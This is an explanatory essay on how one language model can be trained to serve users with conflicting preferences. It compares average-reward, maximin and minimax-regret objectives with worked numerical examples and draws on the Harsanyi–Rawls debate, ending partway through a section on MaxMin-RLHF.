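# Aligning one AI model with people who disagree: maximising average reward or protecting the worst-served group

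## The problem of serving many people with one model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Its developer shapes those replies largely by asking people which of several replies they prefer and adjusting the model accordingly. This is part of AI alignment, the field that aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and preferences. But people disagree about how long an answer should be, for example, or whether a machine should give a frank view of a political dispute. A company that serves them all with the same model needs a rule for combining their preferences. If it doesn't choose one, its training method sets one by default.

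Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers many rules for combining people's preferences into a single choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that applies the theory to language models. A developer can maximise the average benefit across users, prioritise the group the model serves worst, limit the greatest loss any group suffers, or guarantee everyone a minimum benefit. These rules can lead to different replies to the same request even when everyone agrees on the facts and on what each group wants.

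### Training on comparisons

A prompt is a request to a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. For each prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The rule that assigns them is the policy, written π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. A reward r(x, y) is a number for how good the response is, and training aims for a policy that tends to produce responses with high rewards.

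Nobody can write down the reward function for good conversation, but people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can define one, so developers show them responses and record which they prefer. The standard way to use these records is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its general language model of the time, to imitate those answers. The resulting model, before any training on preferences, is the reference policy. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses at a time, for some 33,000 prompts, and a separate network (the reward model) learned to predict which response in a pair they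 would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the policy by reinforcement learning. The model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Getting from comparisons to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which

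P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have the same reward, a person is equally likely to pick either. With the precision β set to 1, people pick the response with the higher reward 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 95% of the time when it leads by three. A higher β describes people who choose more consistently. The developer looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the predictions.

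The last stage of RLHF does not maximise the learned reward alone. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the expected value over the prompts and the policy's responses. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the new policy equals the reference policy π_ref, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Many papers write β for the penalty's strength λ, which invites confusion with the precision in the Bradley–Terry model.

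This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward. At λ = 1, one extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely, relative to its rivals, as it was before. At λ = 0.1 the same point makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Halpern and colleagues draw the consequence for disagreement: when the penalty is weak, a small error in how the reward combines people's judgements can turn into a large error in what the model does.

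RLHF is laborious, because it involves several networks and constant generation of text. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO. They solve the equation above for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + λ log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, Z(x) drops out. What remains is the probability of each human choice as a function of the policy, with no separate reward model. For a pair in which someone preferred y⁺ to y⁻, and with β = 1, DPO minimises

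−log σ( λ log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − λ log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] ).

Each DPO training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger updates for pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF at summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO still relies on a reward function, because the ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy encodes one.

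Developers still use comparisons to build models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, and *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, both describe a DPO stage in training open models. The Jais 2 team took its preferred responses from another language model that acted as judge, so the preferences in the data may not come directly from any person.

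Some developers also write down the values they are aiming for. In the system card it released with Claude Opus 5 in 2026, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help through "preference selection", while training as a whole aims at the values in a written constitution. A constitution does not remove the problem of disagreement because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, somebody still has to combine people's views about which principles belong in it.

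### One reward function and many kinds of user

All these formulas contain a single r. Standard training assumes that one reward function describes everyone, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls the preference homogeneity assumption. Under this assumption annotators are interchangeable, so when two of them disagree about which of two responses is better, the method treats the disagreement as noise around a shared reward function.

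That assumption is reasonable for many prompts. When two people disagree about whether a piece of code works, the cause is one person's mistake rather than a difference in values. But the assumption also covers cases where nobody is mistaken. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even though they were a small group that OpenAI had screened partly for agreement with its own researchers. To save money, the company collected only one label for most comparisons, so it could seldom see where a second contractor would have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that when labellers disagree, the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they write, a developer may want to give that group's labellers more weight.

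Shirali and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement by dividing the population into user types, which are groups of people who share one reward function. The reward function is written r(y; u) for response y and type u, with the prompt omitted for brevity, and each type has a population share p(u). Real people vary more than this, but nobody has enough data to learn a separate reward function for every individual. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example based on film reviews, in which a majority wants positive text and hardly cares about length, while a minority wants concise text and hardly cares about tone.

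An invented example shows what goes wrong with a single reward function. Type A makes up 80% of users and type B the other 20%. A prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. Type A's rewards for them are 10, 8 and 4, and type B's are 0, 2 and 3. Suppose each user chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with β = 1 and their own type's reward function. Then, across the whole population, a beats b in 73% of comparisons, a beats c in 81%, and b beats c in 84%.

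No single reward function can produce these figures. If a beats b more often than not, a must have the higher reward, so it should also beat c more often than b does. But a beats c less often than b does, because nearly all of type B choose c over a, while a fair number choose b over c. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several. RLHF and DPO still return the closest-fitting reward function, but that fit does not in general maximise the average of the types' rewards.

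### Why one policy at all

An obvious reply is to train one model for A and another for B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to moving from an election with one winner to an election with several. Ouyang and colleagues state that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggest that developers could train models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups, and people could use the model whose values they endorse.

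One obstacle to giving each type of user a separate policy is that the developer often does not know a user's type. People ask questions without first stating their preferences, and the model has to respond anyway. Shirali and colleagues give this as the main reason for wanting a single policy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) presents a method for the same situation. The method first trains a separate policy for each type that it can detect in the data, then merges these into one policy for use when the user's type is unknown.

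The other obstacle is that some things should not vary with the user. Shirali and colleagues name truth and safety. Rafailov and colleagues, making a different point, write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Harm to others raises the same difficulty, because instructions for something dangerous can affect people other than the user who wants them. Ouyang and colleagues note that models for particular groups could still affect the wider society.

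Not knowing a user's type is a practical obstacle that shrinks as a model learns more about the person it is talking to. The argument from truth and safety would hold even if the model knew everything about its users, but it proves less than it seems to. If half of the users believe something false, the remedy is to get the facts right, and no method of combining their preferences will do that. The rules for combining preferences matter most where people want different things, no one is in error, and the model either cannot tell whom it is serving or has good reason to treat everyone alike.

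### Three rules for one policy

R(π; u) is the expected reward for type u when the model follows policy π. It is the sum of r(y; u) over all responses y, each weighted by its probability under π. A developer who must choose one policy could use any of these objectives.

Average reward: choose π to maximise Σ_u p(u) R(π; u) − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Maximin: choose π to maximise min_u R(π; u) − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

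Minimax regret: choose π to minimise max_u [ R(π_u; u) − R(π; u) ] + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Maximising the average reward is the utilitarian objective, in which each type counts in proportion to its numbers. Maximin makes the lowest reward that any type receives as high as possible. A type's regret is how much less reward it gets from the chosen policy than from π_u, the policy that would be best for that type alone, and minimax regret makes the largest regret as small as possible. Chidambaram and colleagues also apply the KL penalty when they work out π_u. The penalty limits the reward π_u can earn, so another policy can occasionally earn a type more than its own π_u does, and they count the resulting negative regret as zero.

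The three objectives give completely different results for types A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, this comparison leaves out the KL penalty and assumes the model always gives the same response.

| Response | Reward for A (80%) | Reward for B (20%) | Average | Regret of A | Regret of B | Largest regret | Minimum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
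| b | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Response a has the highest average of the three, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0, so maximising the average picks a. A's favourite response is worth 10 to A, and B's favourite is worth 3 to B. Response b gives A two points less than its favourite and B one point less. Every other response leaves one type with a regret of more than two points, so minimax regret picks b. B is the worst-off type under every response and gets the most from c, so maximin picks c.

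Only average reward depends on the share of users of each type. The option with the highest average would change from a to b if type A shrank to less than half of the users, and to c if it fell below a fifth. Maximin would select c and minimax regret would select b at any mix of the two types. Among a hundred users at the original shares, moving from b to a gives eighty people two points each and takes two points from each of the other twenty. Moving from b to c gives the twenty one point each and takes four points from each of the eighty.

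Maximin and minimax regret are easy to confuse because both are meant to protect people who are served badly. Chakraborty and colleagues measure the harm that single-reward training does to a group by the gap between the group's best policy and the policy it gets, which is close to regret, but their proposed remedy maximises the minimum reward. In the example, that remedy leads to c, the response with the largest regret in the table. All these calculations also assume that a point of reward means the same for A as for B, and shifting or rescaling one type's rewards can change which response is chosen.

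Choosing which column of the table to go by is a moral decision that can't be settled by arithmetic, and a developer makes it even if nobody in the company thinks of it that way. Shirali and colleagues, who argue for the average, also call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and they allow that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight.

Defenders of the average hold that a gain of a given size matters equally whoever receives it, so a good policy produces the largest total gain. Defenders of maximin, such as Chakraborty and colleagues, take the egalitarian view that extra benefit for people who are already well served does not justify leaving a minority with a bad model. Those who favour minimax regret, such as Chidambaram and colleagues, judge a policy by how much each group loses compared with the best it could have had, so a group that no response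 would please much cannot force worse results on everyone else. Others would guarantee every person or group a minimum reward, called a welfare floor, and maximise something else above it. Some would prefer to give different people different models where possible.

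## The case for maximising average reward

Utilitarianism is the view that the best option is the one that produces the most total well-being, whoever receives it. A utilitarian developer would train a model to maximise average reward because, with a fixed set of users, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total. Part of the appeal is that everyone counts equally.

Treating people equally does not by itself justify adding one person's gains to another's. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the philosophers who made utilitarianism famous, offered almost no argument for adding, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments, in papers of 1953 and 1955. Both start from a theory of how a rational person takes risks, without assuming that different people's welfare should be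 added together.

### Measuring preferences with gambles

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under risk. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to turn a person's choices between gambles into numbers. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The utility of any other outcome is the probability at which the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst outcome otherwise. If someone finds a brief answer exactly as good as a 70% chance of a perfect answer and a 30% chance of a useless one, the brief answer has a utility of 0.7 for that person.

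This works if the person's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if P is better than Q, it stays better when the same chance of R is mixed into both.

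A person who satisfies them ranks gambles by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, because doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding five to each, doesn't change their choices.

A language model's policy is a gamble in this sense. If rewards are utilities of this kind, R(π; u) is the policy's expected utility for type u.

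### An equal chance of being anyone

Many economists denied that these numbers had anything to do with social welfare. According to the biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, Harsanyi wrote his 1953 paper to refute these economists. He asked what an impartial but sympathetic observer would choose for a society if they imagined having an equal chance of being any of its members. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), he added that the observer takes on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who hates opera has to judge an opera lover's life as the opera lover would.

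To this observer, a choice for society is a gamble over which person to be. With n people the probability of being each one is 1/n, so a rational observer ranks the options by

(1/n) · u₁ + (1/n) · u₂ + … + (1/n) · uₙ,

which is the average utility. In the earlier example of types A and B, the observer has a 0.8 chance of being an A and a 0.2 chance of being a B, and so picks response a.

The equal weights come from the equal chances, which are themselves a moral assumption, though an attractive one. Harsanyi therefore overstated his case when he concluded that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates" (quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*). The observer must also place everyone's outcomes on a single scale. Two observers who agree about each person's tastes may still disagree about whether Ann's best outcome is better than Bob's, and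 would then calculate different averages. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and argued that people in it would choose maximin.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument does without the observer. It has three premises. Each individual's preferences satisfy expected utility theory. So do preferences "from a social standpoint", by which Harsanyi means somebody's considered judgements about what is better for society. The last premise, the Pareto condition, connects them: if every individual is indifferent between two options, they are equally good for society. From these premises it follows, in the compact statement of Mongin (1994), that social utility has the form

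W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where the a's are fixed weights and b is a constant.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. It involves two people, Ann and Bob, each with a utility scale from 0 to 1. W(p, q) is the social utility of an outcome worth p to Ann and q to Bob, with W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1. The next step is to compare two ways of using a fair coin.

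| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint toss | Ann gets p, Bob gets q | Both get 0 |
| Split toss | Ann gets p, Bob gets 0 | Ann gets 0, Bob gets q |

1. Ann has a half chance of p in either toss, and Bob has a half chance of q. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good for society. Society also ranks gambles by expected utility, so ½W(p, q) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(p, 0) + ½W(0, q). Since W(0, 0) = 0, this gives W(p, q) = W(p, 0) + W(0, q).
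2. An outcome worth p to Ann is, for her, exactly as good as a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability p and her worst otherwise. Bob gets 0 in every case. The Pareto condition therefore makes the two equally good for society, and W(p, 0) = p · W(1, 0). In the same way, W(0, q) = q · W(0, 1).
3. Putting these together, W(p, q) = p · W(1, 0) + q · W(0, 1). Social utility is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

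Adding across people thus follows from the arithmetic of probability. But the proof assumes that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another, so that Ann can get p whether Bob gets q or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi didn't state this assumption until 1992, and that other proofs avoid it but don't give unique weights.

The weights W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) could be almost anything. With only the indifference version of the Pareto condition, they could even be negative, as Harsanyi acknowledges in a note. A stronger version rules out negative weights by requiring that an option be better for society if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It still does not make the weights equal, and "equal" has no clear meaning yet, because doubling Ann's utilities and halving her weight gives the same social ranking.

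Equal weights need a further principle, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in which person has which level of well-being, they are equally good. Suppose one person is at a high level and the other at a low one. Swapping them must leave the sum unchanged, so

u_Ann(high) + u_Bob(low) = u_Ann(low) + u_Bob(high).

Rearranging this shows that a rise from the low level to the high one adds the same amount to the sum whether Ann or Bob receives it. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Theorem*, derive the symmetric formula from a similar condition, anonymity. Both conditions require someone to be able to tell when Ann and Bob are at the same level. Harsanyi acknowledged that further postulates could fix the weights only to the extent that comparisons between people have an objective basis.

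Giving every user the same weight yields the average reward objective. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of users' utilities. Shirali and colleagues use a separate proof to arrive at weighted averages. Their proof concerns which rules give a well-defined policy when comparisons are the only data. They add that unequal weights would require a strong justification.

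### Averaging and majority rule

A utilitarian model doesn't always side with the majority, because a minority's strong preference can outweigh a majority's slight one. Shirali and colleagues give an example. Suppose type A makes up 90% of users and type B the other 10%, and the model can give either a plain answer or one with a joke in it. Type A slightly prefers the joke, but type B finds it offensive.

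| Response | Reward for A (90%) | Reward for B (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer with joke | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |

The joke wins a vote by 90% to 10%, but its average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the plain answer. The results differ because only the average depends on how much each person prefers one answer to the other. Choosing the joke raises type A's reward by 0.5 per person, which adds 0.45 to the average, and lowers type B's by 10.5 per person, which subtracts 1.05. With these rewards, the plain answer would have the higher average even if type B were only 5% of users.

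Maximin and minimax regret would also choose the plain answer, so the example distinguishes averaging from voting but not from its main rivals. Averaging protects type B here only because type B dislikes the joke so much. If the joke lowered each type B person's reward by four points instead of 10.5, their loss would reduce the average by 0.4, less than the 0.45 added by type A's gain, and averaging would favour telling the joke. In the example with responses a, b and c, averaging picks the response that gives type B no reward.

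### The separateness of persons

Rawls objected to this kind of trade. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It is sensible for someone to endure a painful hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarianism applies this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may suffer so that another benefits. A passage reproduced on the web page *fairness* illustrates the objection with six patients. Someone can spare five of them moderate pain only by leaving the sixth in severe pain with nothing in return, and a utilitarian should do so if their combined relief outweighs the sixth patient's pain.

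One reply is that every rule for resolving a conflict leaves somebody uncompensated. When maximin picks response c over response b in the earlier example, the type A users lose four points each and get nothing in return. Since maximin also imposes losses, Rawls's complaint must be that utilitarianism lets small benefits to many people outweigh a large burden on a few, or a burden on people who are already badly off.

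Utilitarians can also deny that they treat society as one big person. The aggregation theorem begins with individuals, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe its Pareto condition as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that an option can be better for society only by being better for someone. This defence is weaker for the impartial observer argument, which does turn a question about several people into one about a single person's gamble. In practice, people seem to distinguish these two kinds of question. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) reports a questionnaire experiment that presented similar choices in two forms, as risky payoffs and as distributions of income among persons. Respondents' rankings differed systematically between the two forms, and the differences held across cultural backgrounds. Harsanyi could answer that he was describing how an impartial person ought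 to judge, but the experiment weakens any claim that the impartial observer argument only describes what people already think about fairness.

Someone who cares about equality for its own sake can reject the theorem's Pareto condition for gambles. The joint toss leaves Ann and Bob both well off or both badly off, while the split toss always leaves one worse off than the other. An egalitarian may therefore prefer the joint toss even though Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two, which the Pareto condition rules out. Greaves counts this among the principled objections to Harsanyi's premises.

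But without the condition, society can choose an option that everyone affected would reject. Suppose society prefers the joint toss strongly enough to choose it even when it gives each person a 49% chance of the good outcome and the split toss gives each a 50% chance. Ann and Bob would both choose the split toss, and society would overrule them although no one else had anything at stake. An egalitarian can accept this and say that equality is worth a small sacrifice by everyone, but it is hard to describe that as defending the individual against the group.

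### Whether utility measures well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but question whether his theorem supports utilitarianism. The numbers in the theorem represent preferences between gambles, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that these numbers rise in proportion to well-being, which is what utilitarianism is about.

Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. In an unequal outcome, one person has 10 units of well-being and another has none. In an equal outcome, each has 4. The unequal outcome has more total well-being, 10 against 8, but the equal outcome has more total utility, 4 against about 3.2. Maximising total utility is then a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The theorem is as consistent with that view as it is with utilitarianism.

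Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Harsanyi needs another premise here. They discuss Bernoulli's hypothesis as that premise. It holds that a gamble is as good for a person as the average well-being it offers. A fifty-fifty chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it would then be as good as keeping what one has. They report that the philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight, but they suggest an indirect defence. Given impartiality, the theorem requires a single attitude to risk for everybody, and neutrality is the natural candidate because it favours neither caution nor risk-taking.

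Even without that premise, the theorem links two questions that people tend to answer separately: how cautious to be about gambling with one person's well-being, and how much priority to give the worse off. Under Harsanyi's premises, the degree of caution and the degree of priority must match, so someone who is neutral about such gambles must be a utilitarian.

Greaves replies that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to any one precise quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as much better" had no settled meaning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several ways to give it one. A researcher could ask how many years in one state of health are worth a year in another, which assumes that well-being adds up over time, or count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, which assumes that each such step is worth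 the same to everyone. Another option is to use preferences between gambles, and on Greaves's account Harsanyi was entitled to choose it. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Ng (1999) defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that gamble-based utility and subjective well-being are the same quantity apart from where the zero lies. Mongin argues more cautiously that at least one of Sen's major objections has an answer, but that several questions of interpretation remain open.

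Greaves's argument answers the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject, but it is less help to someone training a language model. The rewards in RLHF and DPO come from how consistently people choose between responses, and neither method collects choices between gambles. A developer who cites the theorem in support of average reward is therefore assuming that people would accept the gambles those rewards imply.

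### Fair chances

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, attacked the premise that social preferences satisfy expected utility theory. In his example, an indivisible good can go to either of two people, and society is indifferent as to which of them gets it. The good can be allocated by a coin toss or given directly to the first person. *Fairness and risk attitudes* compares the two methods state by state. In one state, the first person gets the good under either method. In the other, the coin gives it to the second person, which by assumption is just as good for society. Expected utility theory therefore implies that tossing the coin is no better than giving the good directly to the first person. Diamond thought it was better, because the coin gives the second person a "fair shake".

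The same case can arise with a language model. Suppose users are split equally between two types, and each type gets one point from its favourite response and nothing from the other type's favourite. Every mixture of the two responses has an average reward of 0.5, so a policy that always favours one type scores as well as one that gives each type its favourite half the time. With the KL penalty added, the best policy is the reference policy, however strongly it favours one type.

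Harsanyi replied that the standards of rational choice apply to social decisions as much as to private ones. A more accommodating reply keeps expected utility theory but describes the outcomes more fully. If being denied any chance is itself bad for the second person, then getting nothing after a fair toss and getting nothing through favouritism are different outcomes, and tossing the coin can be the better choice. *Fairness and risk attitudes* grants that this reply has some merit, but warns that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether that can be done without contradiction.

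For a language model, the redescription would change the mathematics, because the reward r(y; u) depends on the response and the type, and a reward that included fair treatment would also depend on the whole policy π. The objection may also matter less, or at least differently, for a model that people use every day. Someone who asks it hundreds of questions receives a share of favourable answers, not just a chance of one, so the dispute becomes about how to distribute good answers between groups.

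### Intense and exaggerated preferences

When a model maximises average reward, a small group with extreme rewards can determine what everyone else gets. In the joke example, if type B's reward were −100 instead of −10, the plain answer would have the higher average even if only one user in 200 were type B.

If those users really would suffer that much, a utilitarian sees nothing to fix. The other 199 lose half a point each, and an impartial observer would accept that loss to avoid a small chance of a much larger one. Harsanyi also argued that when two people show no observable difference, it is bad inductive reasoning to suppose that one has a greater capacity for satisfaction. A group that wants its losses to count for more therefore needs evidence of such a difference.

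The worry that people will exaggerate is harder to answer, because a developer who acts on the strength of people's preferences gives them a reason to overstate it. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to count only the direction of each person's preference on each question, so that nobody gains by reporting −100 instead of −10. But in the joke example, this method counts nine votes in ten in favour and ignores how strongly the minority objects, which was the reason not to tell the joke. The average protects a minority from a majority only when the developer can trust the minority's reports of how much it would lose.

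## The case for protecting the worst-off group

Maximising average reward can leave a large group with nothing. Suppose 55% of users are type A and 45% are type B, and each of 1,000 prompts has two possible responses, one worth a point only to type A users and the other worth a point only to type B users. On every prompt, the response type A prefers has an average reward of 0.55 and the other has 0.45, so a model that maximises the average always gives the response type A prefers. A type A user who sends all 1,000 prompts gets 1,000 points, and a type B user who sends them all gets none.

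Political theorists call a group in B's position a persistent minority. Averaging over all the prompts together doesn't help B, because each prompt contributes to the average separately and B's past losses don't make a later gain count for more. B would win a prompt only if it cared about the answer more than about 1.2 times as much as A does. A developer who follows maximin compares the two types' totals instead. Giving each type its favourite on half of the prompts leaves both with 500 points and lowers the average only from 0.55 to 0.50.

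Egalitarians think a developer should accept that fall. They disagree about the reason, and about how large a fall would be too much.

### Choosing without knowing the odds

Harsanyi's impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone. In Rawls's thought experiment, the original position, people choose the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own wealth, talents, religion or values, and they can't estimate how likely they are to hold any particular place in society. Rawls argued that they should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

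He agreed that this is usually a bad way to make decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it rational under three conditions:

- There is little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The maximin choice guarantees something the person can live with, and the person cares relatively little about gaining more than that.
- Every alternative could lead to an outcome the person could not accept.

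Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role in his argument and relied mainly on the claim that one option guarantees an acceptable life while the others risk an intolerable one. His clearest example is freedom of conscience. He argues that people who would gamble their right to practise their religion for a chance of a higher income don't understand what it is to have a religion.

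Critics often say this reasoning assumes an excessive fear of risk. Rawls replied that people behind the veil don't know whether they enjoy risk, and that it is sensible for anyone to protect what matters most to them, just as it is to insure a house. They also choose only once and cannot recover a loss later. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is about morality more than decision theory. On his reading, Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls left out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality.

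This argument supports less than it may seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls used it mainly to defend basic liberties and fair opportunities. He needed other arguments for the difference principle, his rule that social and economic inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls wrote that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". A developer who maximises the lowest group's reward is using maximin in the first sense.

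Another of Rawls's arguments is about what people can sincerely agree to. Under a utilitarian rule, the worst-off have to accept lower prospects so that people who are already better off can have still more, and Rawls thought few could do that without resentment. Maximin is easier to justify to the people who lose by it, because any other policy would leave somebody at least as badly off as the worst-off person is under maximin. Their losses also benefit people who have less than they do, unlike the losses Rawls objected to. When the model gives response c instead of b, for instance, type A's loss benefits type B, who has less than A under either response.

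Rawls's three conditions do not hold for most of what a chatbot does. A developer can usually estimate roughly how many users belong to each type, and nothing in the earlier example suggests that type B would find response b intolerable. The conditions are closer to being met when a bad answer could cause someone to lose their health, their legal rights or their freedom to live by their beliefs.

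### How much priority

Maximin gives no guidance when nothing can be done for the worst-off group. Suppose the earlier example also had a type C that got no reward from any of the three responses. The minimum would then be zero whatever the model did, and maximin would rank all the responses equally. Leximin, a refinement that Rawls also described, breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off group under each policy, then the third, and so on. Here it would compare type B's rewards and choose c. But if type C preferred response a by even a hundredth of a point, leximin would choose a, and every type B user would get three points less than from c.

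A milder view gives the worse off extra weight but not absolute priority. This is prioritarianism, which Harsanyi's theorem failed to rule out and which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view. It differs from valuing equality for its own sake. Lowering type A's reward without raising anyone else's would make the two types more equal, but on the priority view that change is not an improvement in any respect. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* concludes that Rawls's argument for maximin is not compelling, but it leaves room for the priority view because it treats simple addition as only one of many functions that morality might require people to maximise.

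Economists often write these possibilities as a single family of functions. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, apply it to chatbots. For user types, it can be written as

W(π) = [ 1 / (1 − γ) ] · Σ_u p(u) R(π; u)^(1−γ).

The number γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0, the formula gives the average reward. At γ = 1 it would divide by zero, but as γ approaches 1 it ranks policies in the same order as Σ_u p(u) log R(π; u), and so by the product of all users' rewards, which is called Nash welfare. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

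For values of γ in between, one more point for someone with two is worth 4^γ times as much as one more point for someone with eight. The table applies this to responses a, b and c, again assuming that 80% of users are type A and that the model always gives the same response.

| γ | Weight of a point at reward 2, relative to reward 8 | Response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 1 | a |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 4 | b |
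| 2 | 16 | b |
| 4 | 256 | c |
| No limit (maximin) | No limit | c |

The choice changes from a to b at a γ of about 0.5, and from b to c at about 3.4. Someone who thinks response a neglects type B therefore doesn't have to accept c. Nash welfare already rules out a, because type B's reward of zero makes the product zero. The calculation therefore depends heavily on where each type's zero lies, a problem it shares with maximin.

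Using γ = 0 or maximin still means choosing γ, though people who find that choice arbitrary may prefer these options for their simplicity.

### Maximin in training

The first prominent attempt to train language models this way was MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024. Their starting point is a result about the shared reward model of standard RLHF. They prove that, for type u,

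reward error ≥ ε (1 − p(u)) / (4D).

The error is the distance between the parameters of the shared reward model and those of the model that would fit type u alone. D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe a response. With two types, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With more types, ε measures how much further u is from some comparison type than any other type is. The guaranteed error is larger for types with distinctive preferences and smaller for types with many members. If two types make up 80% and 20% of users, the guaranteed error is four times as large for the smaller type.

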